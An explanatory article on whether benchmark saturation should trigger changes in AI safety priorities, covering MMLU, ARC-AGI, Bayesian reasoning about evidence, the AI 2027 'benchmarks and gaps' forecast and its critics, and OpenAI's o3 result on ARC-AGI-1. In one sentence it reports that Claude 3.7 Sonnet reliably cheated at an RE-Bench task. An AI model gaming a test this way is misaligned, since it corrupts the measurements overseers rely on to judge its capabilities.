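# Benchmark saturation as a trigger for changing AI safety priorities

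## Benchmarks, saturation and the decisions that might hang on them

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, bugs in computer code or visual puzzles, and the score is usually the share that a system gets right. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the highest mark achievable in practice that their scores no longer distinguish them. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, warned in its 2026 edition that tests meant to stay hard for years saturate in months, as quoted by Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

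AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. People who do or fund this work have to plan around a guess about how soon very capable systems will arrive. A saturated benchmark seems to be new evidence about that timing. Some take it as a reason to redirect safety work at once, while others conclude only that the field needs a harder test.

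### How a benchmark produces a score

The Massive Multitask Language Understanding test (MMLU) illustrates how a benchmark usually works. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources such as practice exams, and 14,079 of them make up the test itself. A language model, a system that predicts text, receives up to five solved examples from a subject, then a new question, then the word "Answer:". It assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the most probable letter counts as its answer. The score is the percentage of answers that match the answer key. Random guessing gives 25%. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, scored 43.9%.

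Other benchmarks have no answer key. In coding tests, a computer runs the system's program and checks what it does. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games, scores systems on how few actions they take. For each level, it divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1% for that level. One that finishes every level in twice the human number of actions scores 25%, which is the score expected from random guessing on MMLU, so percentages from different benchmarks are not comparable.

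To give a score meaning, designers often compare it with a human baseline, the result that people get on the same tasks. This baseline depends heavily on who is tested. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that workers without special training, hired through an online marketplace, scored 34.5% on MMLU. They estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real examination results where available and what they called an "educated guess" elsewhere. When the test was released, GPT-3 was already above the first baseline but about 46 points below the second.

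For human baselines, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI, and drawing them from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, calls on developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them. Practice varies a good deal. The baseline for ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles, rests on 316 participants and 400 tasks, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). For ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation keeps only games that at least two of them finish. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore describes what a panel of ten can do between them, and an ordinary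 member of the panel may well fail some.

### The tests that recur

Eight benchmarks come up again and again in arguments about saturation.

- MMLU (2020): the examination in 57 subjects described above.
- GPQA Diamond (2023): 198 graduate-level science questions that specialists answer reliably and that most other people get wrong even with a search engine.
- Humanity's Last Exam (2025): 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI compiled when older examinations had become too easy.
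- SWE-bench Verified (2024): 500 real problems from public software projects, where the system must change the code so that the project's automated tests pass.
- FrontierMath (2024): original mathematics problems, the hardest at research level, from the research institute Epoch AI.
- ARC-AGI-1 (2019): coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, at about 30 seconds each for a person.
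- ARC-AGI-2 (2025): puzzles in the same format that need several steps of reasoning, at about 300 seconds each.
- ARC-AGI-3 (2026): turn-based games without instructions, in which the player must also work out what the goal is.

### Human level, the ceiling, and telling systems apart

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 language benchmarks, found no agreed definition of "saturated". Some authors use the word to mean that systems have reached human performance, others that scores have hit a fixed limit, and others that the leading systems have become statistically indistinguishable.

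A test can still have room to measure progress after AI systems reach human level, the event that headlines tend to report. In 2023 the best system on a test of questions about images scored 84.3% against a human baseline of about 80%, which left almost 16 points of the scale unused (Stanford HAI, *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, 2023). AI systems reached human level on GPQA within a year of its release in 2023, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA clearly saturated but also credits it with "remarkable staying power". On some tasks, human level has no special significance. A system that matches the best human programmer at making a numerical program run faster can still go on to do better, and Epoch AI sees no reason to call such a benchmark saturated at that point.

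A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a system can achieve on it in practice. It is often below 100%, because some questions have a wrong answer in the key or more than one defensible answer. Progress can slow sharply near the ceiling. On ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled pictures, the best system reached 91% in 2021, and another year of work added 0.1 percentage points. Nobody knows beforehand where the ceiling is, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in. This is practical, but that score alone can't show whether systems have reached a true limit or progress has only paused.

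How useful a test is for distinguishing between systems depends partly on how many questions it has. Assuming the systems' errors are unrelated, two systems scoring about 93% on 198 questions would have to differ by roughly five percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, while a gap of 0.7 points would be enough on MMLU's 14,079 questions with scores around 90%. A small test can therefore stop being useful for ranking the leading systems while real differences between them remain.

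Leading systems can also score about the same while far below the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and point out that a new method of building AI can end it and make the test useful again. They reserve "saturation" for benchmarks on which the leaders are both indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, and they turn this definition into a statistical index. This strict definition is the useful one for planning because it keeps the claim that a test has stopped yielding information separate from the claim that AI has matched some group of people. It also leaves open whether systems have mastered the task. They may have if the test is well made, but saturation of a poor test may hide weaknesses that the test never reached.

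### Priority shifts and the cost of a wrong one

A trigger is an observation meant to set off a change of plan. Here the change is a priority shift, meaning a change in which AI safety work gets money, staff and attention, or in how strict safeguards are.

A research organisation shifts its priorities when it moves staff from work that might produce results in ten years, such as basic theory or training students, to measures that developers could use within one or two years, such as tools for monitoring AI systems as they work. Nikola Jurkovic gave advice of this sort in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024). At the time, he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, within three years. He wrote that anyone whose plans assumed ten or twenty years should probably change or accelerate them. The field uses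 the term "short timelines" for the view that AI able to do most human intellectual work will arrive within a few years.

A developer can change its safety priorities by tightening its safeguards, for instance by guarding a model's files more closely against theft. In a talk, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, the policy lead of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described tests of dangerous capability as thresholds for imposing security requirements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the developer Anthropic, made a similar promise in November 2026, when he announced new steps to strengthen the company's safety and security practices as AI improves quickly, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

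For a government, the equivalent might be to draft emergency powers, such as the power to inspect a data centre or halt a model's training. Jurkovic wanted such plans ready before there was political will to use them. He expected that otherwise people without the relevant expertise would write them once that will existed.

An organisation that shifts its priorities too early may drop work that takes years of continuous effort and cannot be rushed at the end, such as training a generation of researchers or negotiating an agreement between states. If the expected emergency does not come, the organisation will reach the 2030s without the people and institutions it then needs. It will also lose credibility, since officials who have prepared for one false alarm will probably respond more slowly to the next. Safeguards introduced too early hinder harmless uses and reduce the goodwill that stricter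 ones may later require.

Shifting too late can do more harm, and some of it is permanent. Dangerous systems may be in use before anyone has built the means to monitor or contain them. Stolen model files cannot be recovered. Decisions may already be made in private, without outsiders. Jurkovic took that prospect seriously enough to urge people to move immediately into the few places with influence.

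Many in the field conclude that people who are unsure about timelines should lean towards planning for short ones, because long-term work can start later if there turns out to be more time, whereas work for a two-year horizon cannot be postponed. This argument is good for projects that can wait but weak for those that need the intervening years. It also applies better to an engineer already at a leading developer, who gives up little by preparing for short timelines, than to a student who would give up a great deal by abandoning her training.

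An organisation that rebuilt its programme around each revision of Jurkovic's AGI forecast would have changed course twice in less than two years. In December 2024 his median date for AGI was the end of 2027. In February 2026 he moved it to the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too high and the real-world effects were smaller than he expected. In November 2026 he moved it back to about the end of 2027.

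### Why benchmark results get the role of trigger

Jurkovic attributed that last revision mainly to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an eleven-week investigation for which Anthropic gave outside researchers access to internal data and staff. The evidence included benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, its models had improved since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express repeated these figures in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so others cannot check how METR drew its conclusions from it.

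Benchmark results have few of these drawbacks. They are public, whereas deeper testing depends on companies that grant access voluntarily and for short periods, a complaint reported in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They are also numbers, so an organisation can write a threshold into a plan and anyone can see whether a system has passed it. This is harder to judge when a threshold is defined in words. For example, Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

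Benchmarks are also cheap to run, though not to build. Even on ARC-AGI-3, an expensive benchmark, fully testing a leading model costs tens of thousands of dollars. Results come early, often on the day a model is released, while its effects on employment, science or crime may not appear for months or years.

Developers have already used GPQA scores in their safety assessments, as Transformer reported. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk stays below some upper bound, and that a test can no longer provide that bound once systems get nearly everything right. On this argument, saturation calls for a response even from someone who has no view about timelines, because a safeguard has stopped working.

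Past cases support both readings of a beaten test. Language models overtook people on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year, and reached human level on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about a year after its release. Hendrycks and colleagues still judged language models to be well below people at understanding language as a whole, and concluded that such tests were missing important parts of it. The ARC Prize Foundation reads the results on its own benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, the opposite way. That benchmark went unbeaten for five years while models grew enormously, and then scores rose steeply with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. The foundation regards this as an accurate signal of a real change in what AI could do, though it has an interest in the standing of its own test. Anyone allocating a budget has to judge which of these precedents a new result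 resembles, usually before its effects in the world are visible. How much can be inferred about risk from a benchmark's saturation, and when is that enough to justify a change of priorities?

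## How much a passed test should change a decision

An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, the theorem that describes how a probability should change with new evidence, turns this idea into arithmetic. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule is then:

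odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the observation looks.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A funder believes there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI capability is near, say within two years. She then learns that a well-known benchmark is saturated. Developers have been training their systems on similar questions for years, so she thinks the benchmark had a 95% chance of saturating by now if dangerous capability is near, and an 80% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 95/80, or about 1.19. Her odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.30, a probability of about 23%.

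Suppose instead that the same benchmark saturates in a year when hardly anyone expected it to, which she considers 60% likely if danger is near and 20% likely if it is not. The ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 0.75 and her estimate to 43%. Or suppose that evaluators watch an AI system carry out a whole dangerous task, from planning to result, under realistic conditions. If she considers that 60% likely if danger is near and 5% likely if it is not, the ratio is 12 and her estimate goes to 75%.

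| Invented observation | Chance if danger is near | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark saturates, as expected | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 23% | 6% |
| Benchmark saturates in a surprising year | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% | 11% |
| AI completes a dangerous task end to end | 60% | 5% | 12 | 75% | 10% |

The funder learns a good deal from when the benchmark saturates but almost nothing from the fact that it does, because she expected saturation either way. If a benchmark that everyone expected to saturate still had not, her estimate would drop to 6%, a larger change in the odds than the early result produced.

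Two surprising results in one year would have a combined ratio of 9 and raise her estimate to 69%, but only if they were independent evidence, which they usually are not. When one new model beats several benchmarks in the same week, the first result provides most of the information.

### Finding out what people expected

It is hard to estimate the chance that a benchmark would have been saturated this year anyway, and forecasts written down beforehand are the best source for it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares such forecasts with the scores that followed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best score was 72% when the forecasters made their predictions. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 88%, and the actual result was 81%. That score alone looked close to saturation, but because it was below the forecast, it was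 mild evidence of slower progress than expected.

Some of those forecasters had expected a high score because developers tune their models to this benchmark and because scores tend to rise quickly once they start to climb. Both are reasons to expect saturation whether or not danger is near, so they bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

Results in early 2026 were surprising in the other direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a member of METR's staff, describes software engineering forecasts that felt much too conservative to their author a month later. At the time of the forecasts, the best model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert around five hours. The trend since 2019 implied that this task length would rise to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

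A writer at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, described a similar experience in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The writer changed their view only slightly after two models performed well above expectations, since some models are bound to be large jumps. When the next releases also beat expectations, the writer made a bigger revision. That is sound practice, though repeated surprises in one direction may partly reflect initial estimates that were too low.

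### Error costs, lead time and reversibility

The funder's decision should depend on both the probability that the danger is near and the harm each possible mistake would do. She could raise a false alarm by changing her plans when the danger is not near, or miss the danger by keeping them when it is. If a false alarm does harm F and a miss does harm M, she does better on average by changing her plans when that probability is above F / (F + M).

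If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and only the end-to-end result among the three invented observations should change her decision. If a miss is twice as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 33%, so the surprising saturation is enough and the expected one is not. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and she should have acted at her original 20%, before any benchmark result. People who say the stakes are too high to wait for more evidence are in effect making this last argument. If they are right about how much worse a miss is, saturation is irrelevant as a trigger because action was already justified.

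The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on whether the action can be reversed. Little is lost if three engineers draft a monitoring plan in response to a false alarm, but closing a research programme is hard to undo. An organisation can therefore draft the plan on weak evidence and require strong evidence before closing the programme, rather than changing everything at once.

Observations also differ in the kind of mistake they are likely to cause. In the invented example, the expected saturation would occur in 80% of cases where danger is not near, so an organisation that acted on it would raise many false alarms. Acting on the end-to-end result would raise few, but that result would be missing in 40% of cases where danger is near. It may also come late, since a system that can complete a dangerous task in a test can perhaps complete it elsewhere.

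Lead time, the interval between a signal and the event it warns of, has to be longer than the preparation takes. A signal that comes 18 months ahead is early enough for a security upgrade that takes a year but too late for a training programme that takes three. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", early achievements that would show human-level AI to be approaching. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that if there is not ample time between the canaries and AGI, people should start worrying well before the canaries appear.

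### The case for acting on saturation

The best case for treating saturation as a trigger concerns a carefully chosen test, and its proponents accept that passing the test is not itself dangerous. They argue that some benchmarks resemble the work that matters so closely that, once AI saturates them, one can estimate how much progress remains before it can do that work. They expect this progress to come faster than past trends suggest, because AI systems will by then be speeding up AI research. Waiting for the last obstacle to fall would therefore give much less warning than starting the estimate at saturation.

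*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", defined as AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 times as many copies as the company has research engineers. The forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development that Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic prefer a method they call "benchmarks and gaps".

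The method starts by estimating when AI systems will saturate RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research engineering. Its tasks include writing programs that train models and making existing code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks. They dropped one because models could succeed by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model on the benchmark, reliably cheated at it. The median human scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and Claude scored roughly 0.6 when allowed several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, about what they thought the best human would average in eight hours. This threshold is fixed somewhat below their estimate of the ceiling (1.67), and it does not depend on whether the benchmark can still distinguish between the leading systems.

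They then fitted an S-shaped curve to past record scores, assuming that scores would level off at around 2.0. The curve reached 1.5 in 2026. Jurkovic's personal forecast was an 80% range of August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's was September 2025 to January 2031.

Lifland and Jurkovic expected such a system to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks, though it would sometimes manage hours of work with little help. They listed the abilities it would still lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, each would take. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

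| Gap after RE-Bench saturation | Lifland (months) | Jurkovic (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
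| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These medians add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months, but the totals are only a rough guide because the medians of lopsided ranges do not strictly add.

The estimate for month-long tasks shows how the method works. Lifland's middle estimate was that a system that saturated RE-Bench would complete tasks of about 2.7 hours with 80% reliability. His middle estimate for the level required was about 89 hours, which is five doublings away. At his central guess of three months per doubling, that would take 15 months. The full simulation gave 18 months.

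Estimates of other gaps rely more on judgement. Saturating RE-Bench involves changing about 250 lines of code, while the milestone for complex codebases involves changing more than 20,000 lines, in files that total over 500,000. RE-Bench also lets a system check its score at any time. The FutureSearch forecasters noted that AI agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Real projects rarely provide such a score, which helps explain why FutureSearch put this gap at 18 months.

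The last step converts months of progress at the 2024 pace into calendar time. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI would speed up the search for better algorithms by 5% to 60% at saturation, and that a superhuman coder would multiply the pace of that search by 8.5 (Lifland's median) or 5.5 (Jurkovic's). The simulation raised the pace gradually between those points. It also subtracted a little time because companies have better models than they have released. The median date for a superhuman coder was 2027 with Jurkovic's numbers, 2028 with Lifland's and 2032 with FutureSearch's.

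### Criticism, and what the forecasters use now

In June 2025 a pseudonymous writer, titotal, published a long critique of the forecast. Titotal complained that the saturation dates in the simulation came from the forecasters' own ranges, not from the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that praises the critique's detail but disputes its broader conclusions, repeats this finding. Titotal also objected that the curve assumes its own result. Lifland and Jurkovic had reported that the saturation date was not very sensitive to where scores levelled off, but they had tried only levels above 1.5, and a curve that levels off at 1.4 never reaches saturation.

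*Comments on AI 2027* raises the more general problem that people are poor at listing the abilities a job requires, so when AI systems close the gaps on the list, new ones turn up. A respondent there answers that it was usually clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would leave AI far from superhuman coding, but grants that people once thought chess required general intelligence. The row for "anything overlooked" is meant to allow for this problem, and its estimates range from 3 months to nearly 15.

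*Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, by the FutureSearch forecasters, roughly accepts the saturation forecast but argues that a system that saturates RE-Bench might still be very far from a superhuman coder. FutureSearch and Lifland used the same range of dates for saturation, yet their forecasts ended up four years apart. This is a weakness of RE-Bench as a trigger, because saturation exactly on schedule would have given nobody a reason to prefer one forecast to the other. Lifland's own 80% range for the month-long-task gap ran from 2 to 144 months, which is too wide for most organisations to build a timetable on.

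In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters disagreed with most of the criticisms and thought that the mistakes titotal had found did not make the model bad. A second version, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, acknowledges "a few outright errors". Correcting the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler of the two models, which extends METR's time-horizon trend. The forecasters also defended modelling itself, arguing that "the alternative to modeling is vibes" and that people rehearse a possible invasion of Taiwan in war games without expecting to predict the war. This is a fair defence of building the model, but an organisation that changes its plans when a benchmark saturates needs a reasonably accurate estimate of what comes next.

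Lifland had already revised the benchmarks-and-gaps model in May 2025, which moved his median from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, eight months, came from better treatment of diminishing returns in software research. A note added in December 2025 disclosed a coding error that had inflated the research speed-ups on the way to a superhuman coder. In one example, the program multiplied the pace of research by 3.06 at the halfway point instead of the intended 1.87. The error shifted the median by about nine months.

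A new model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), replaced both methods that month. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier models had, largely because its makers now expected less acceleration before that point. By *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), each forecaster weighted three ways of estimating the date, and the model combined them. The update put the pace of events at 70% to 90% of what *AI 2027* had predicted. By that measure the scenario was too fast but much closer than a forecast of decades would have been, which counts in favour of the people who took it seriously.

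### Whether any event will produce agreement

Even if a benchmark result were strong evidence, people would still have to agree that it was. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that they ever would.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, and students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10%. He thinks people do not want to look frightened, so they look calm while checking how others react, and everyone sees a room full of calm people. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but it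 gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so no one will look foolish for leaving.

He thinks there will be no such alarm for AGI because people will be able to dispute every sign. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Outsiders had little chance of predicting what the people doing the work did not.

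Yudkowsky argues that people do not know beforehand how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, observers learned mainly that a machine could play chess with methods of little use elsewhere. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, which beat leading players of the board game Go, more seriously because its methods were more general. The funder in the example should therefore consider how the system passed as well as how surprising the date was, and lower the likelihood ratio if the system used a shortcut that works only on that test.

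He also suggested that people check their reasons for waiting by imagining that everyone believed AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and agreed that a certain policy was right in that case. If acting now feels very different from acting in that imagined world, embarrassment is probably holding them back.

Katja Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, doubts that even fire alarms work like this. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by actors stayed in her seat while an alarm rang. Grace thinks that when people do leave a building, it is often because someone in authority tells them to, because the noise is unbearable, or because the alarm woke them. She also points out that societies have acted on many dangers without a decisive moment. Concern about the ozone layer began with a few scientists and led to a national review in 1976, then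 to bans on the chemicals responsible. Biologists held a conference on the risks of recombinant DNA after a similar build-up, though some colleagues were opposed until the end.

Grace accepted that fear of embarrassment makes people slower to respond to risk. She advised correcting for that bias and continuing to read the evidence. She did not think the absence of an alarm was a reason for someone to act if their best guess had been that no action was needed.

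Both writers chose examples that suit their arguments. Wright and Fermi are famous partly because they were wrong about their own inventions, and Grace's cases are mostly dangers that people did eventually address. The smoke experiment is also weaker evidence than it seems, because there was no fire and, as Grace observes, the groups that stayed calm were correct.

*AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* proposes a checkable standard: an event counts as a fire alarm if it makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote a book on aligning AI with human values, did at the time. That is a very high bar for a test score. The argument over *AI 2027* supports Yudkowsky, since forecasters who expected RE-Bench to be saturated at the same time could not agree on what would follow. But it also supports Grace, since Lifland changed his numbers within weeks of receiving criticism, and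 the group has kept revising them in public without waiting for the rest of the field to agree. Yudkowsky's picture of general paralysis also fits poorly with a survey Grace cited in 2021, in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Concern about ozone, however, had years to spread. If a dangerous capability follows a warning by 18 months, gradual persuasion may finish too late. Grace's most useful observation for this problem is that people build fire alarms. Long before a fire, someone decides how much smoke should set off the siren and what everyone must do when it sounds, and can do so without looking frightened. An organisation can likewise fix its response to a benchmark result before the result arrives. It then needs agreement only among its own members. It still has to pick a result with a high likelihood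 ratio, and if Yudkowsky is right about chess, the results that sound most impressive beforehand will often be poor choices.

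## One case in detail: OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called o3 had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first ARC benchmark. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model from earlier that year, had scored 5%. The result could be taken as a sign that AGI was close, or as the product of special training and a huge computing bill, and both readings can now be checked against later events.

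### The test and its rules

The AI researcher François Chollet published the benchmark in 2019, together with a definition of intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of the tasks. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. Every task has a different rule, so memorised solutions should be useless. The tasks require only knowledge that children typically have before the age of four, such as the idea of an object and simple counting. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

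The benchmark has 400 public training tasks, which anyone may practise on, and 400 public evaluation tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models on another 100 "semi-private" tasks. It does not publish these, but it has to send them to the companies' servers, so they might leak. The foundation uses a fully private set to decide its competition.

ARC Prize had set two rules before it tested o3, and *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes both. Its public leaderboard accepted only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, a limit that still applies according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Its Grand Prize was reserved for an efficient, open-source solution that scored 85%.

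### What o3 did, and what Chollet concluded

ARC Prize tested the model, which it later called o3-preview, at two levels of computation that OpenAI had chosen. With 6 attempts per task, the model scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks and 82.8% on the public evaluation tasks. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% and 91.5%. The higher level used about 170 times as much computation and raised the semi-private score by about 12 percentage points. The model wrote about 56,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt at both levels, so the extra computation went into more attempts, not longer ones.

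The 75.7% result took first place on the leaderboard. ARC Prize said that day, in a statement quoted in Zvi's *o3 oh my*, that the 87.5% result was not eligible. That result exceeded the Grand Prize's 85% threshold by only 2.5 percentage points, and o3 was neither open-source nor efficient. ARC Prize held its 2025 competition on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The best entry scored 24%, and ARC Prize (2025) reported that the Grand Prize remained unclaimed.

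In the foundation's report on o3, Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough" and said that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating. Four years of larger models had raised the score from 0% to 5%, while simple programs that try huge numbers of possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier. He concluded that a bigger model of the same kind would not have achieved o3's score. In his view, an ordinary language model stores millions of small procedures and retrieves the one that fits the prompt, which fails when none of them fits. He guessed that o3 generates many chains of reasoning and uses another model to evaluate them, which lets it combine old procedures into a new one. OpenAI had not published its method, and Chollet acknowledged that he was speculating.

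He was equally firm that o3 was not AGI. Even with 1,024 attempts, it failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, including some that people find straightforward. He expected it to score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, then in preparation, and thought a smart person would score over 95% without training. His criterion for AGI was that nobody could create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

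### Practice, price and cheaper solvers

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 tasks. Those tasks are meant for practice, and the scored tasks have different rules, so the training did not show the model the answers. It could still have helped a great deal by teaching the model the format and the kinds of rules that the designers tend to use. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so outsiders cannot tell how many points it added. In a later post, ARC Prize wrote of 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 "dataset", which could include evaluation tasks, but its original note specifies the training set.

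The cost estimates have caused more confusion because OpenAI never sold o3-preview. ARC Prize instead multiplied the number of tokens by another model's price, and it has changed which model it uses twice. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original cost of $6,677 for the 400 public tasks with 6 attempts each, which implies about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which was about ten times as high and made o1-pro OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation, thought o1-pro was closer to the true cost because o3 used so much computation, but called it "still a proxy", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. In December 2025 the foundation switched again, to the price of o3-pro.

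The table applies each price to the same token counts for the semi-private tasks. The last row matches ARC Prize's current figures.

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 attempts | Cost per task, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

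Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported the first of these revisions. ARC Prize's current page still includes a figure from that revision, $167 per task for the 6-attempt run on the public tasks. That figure fits the o1-pro price, whereas the o3-pro price would give about $22.

The 6-attempt run on all 100 semi-private tasks cost about $2,000 at the first price, $20,000 at the second and $2,680 at the third. Whether its 75.7% score met the $10,000 limit therefore depended on which other model's price the foundation used. The 1,024-attempt run cost at least 34 times the limit at any of these prices. An organisation that writes a cost limit into a trigger should also specify how it will calculate the cost of a model that has no price.

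As another reason for caution, Chollet reported that a large combination of low-cost entries from the foundation's competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, could already score 81% on the private tasks. These programs, built for this one benchmark, had together almost reached the prize target, and nobody considered them AGI. Chollet and colleagues describe a later network that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Another later system scored 20% with no training before it saw the puzzle it had to solve. A high score alone was therefore poor evidence of general ability. o3's score was surprising because it came from a language model, a type of system that had barely made progress on the benchmark in four years.

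### The o3 that customers received

In April 2025 OpenAI released a different model under the name o3. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. It scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, far below the 30% that Chollet had suggested as an upper limit for the stronger preview. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the figure off its leaderboard because the tasks that came back first tended to be easier.

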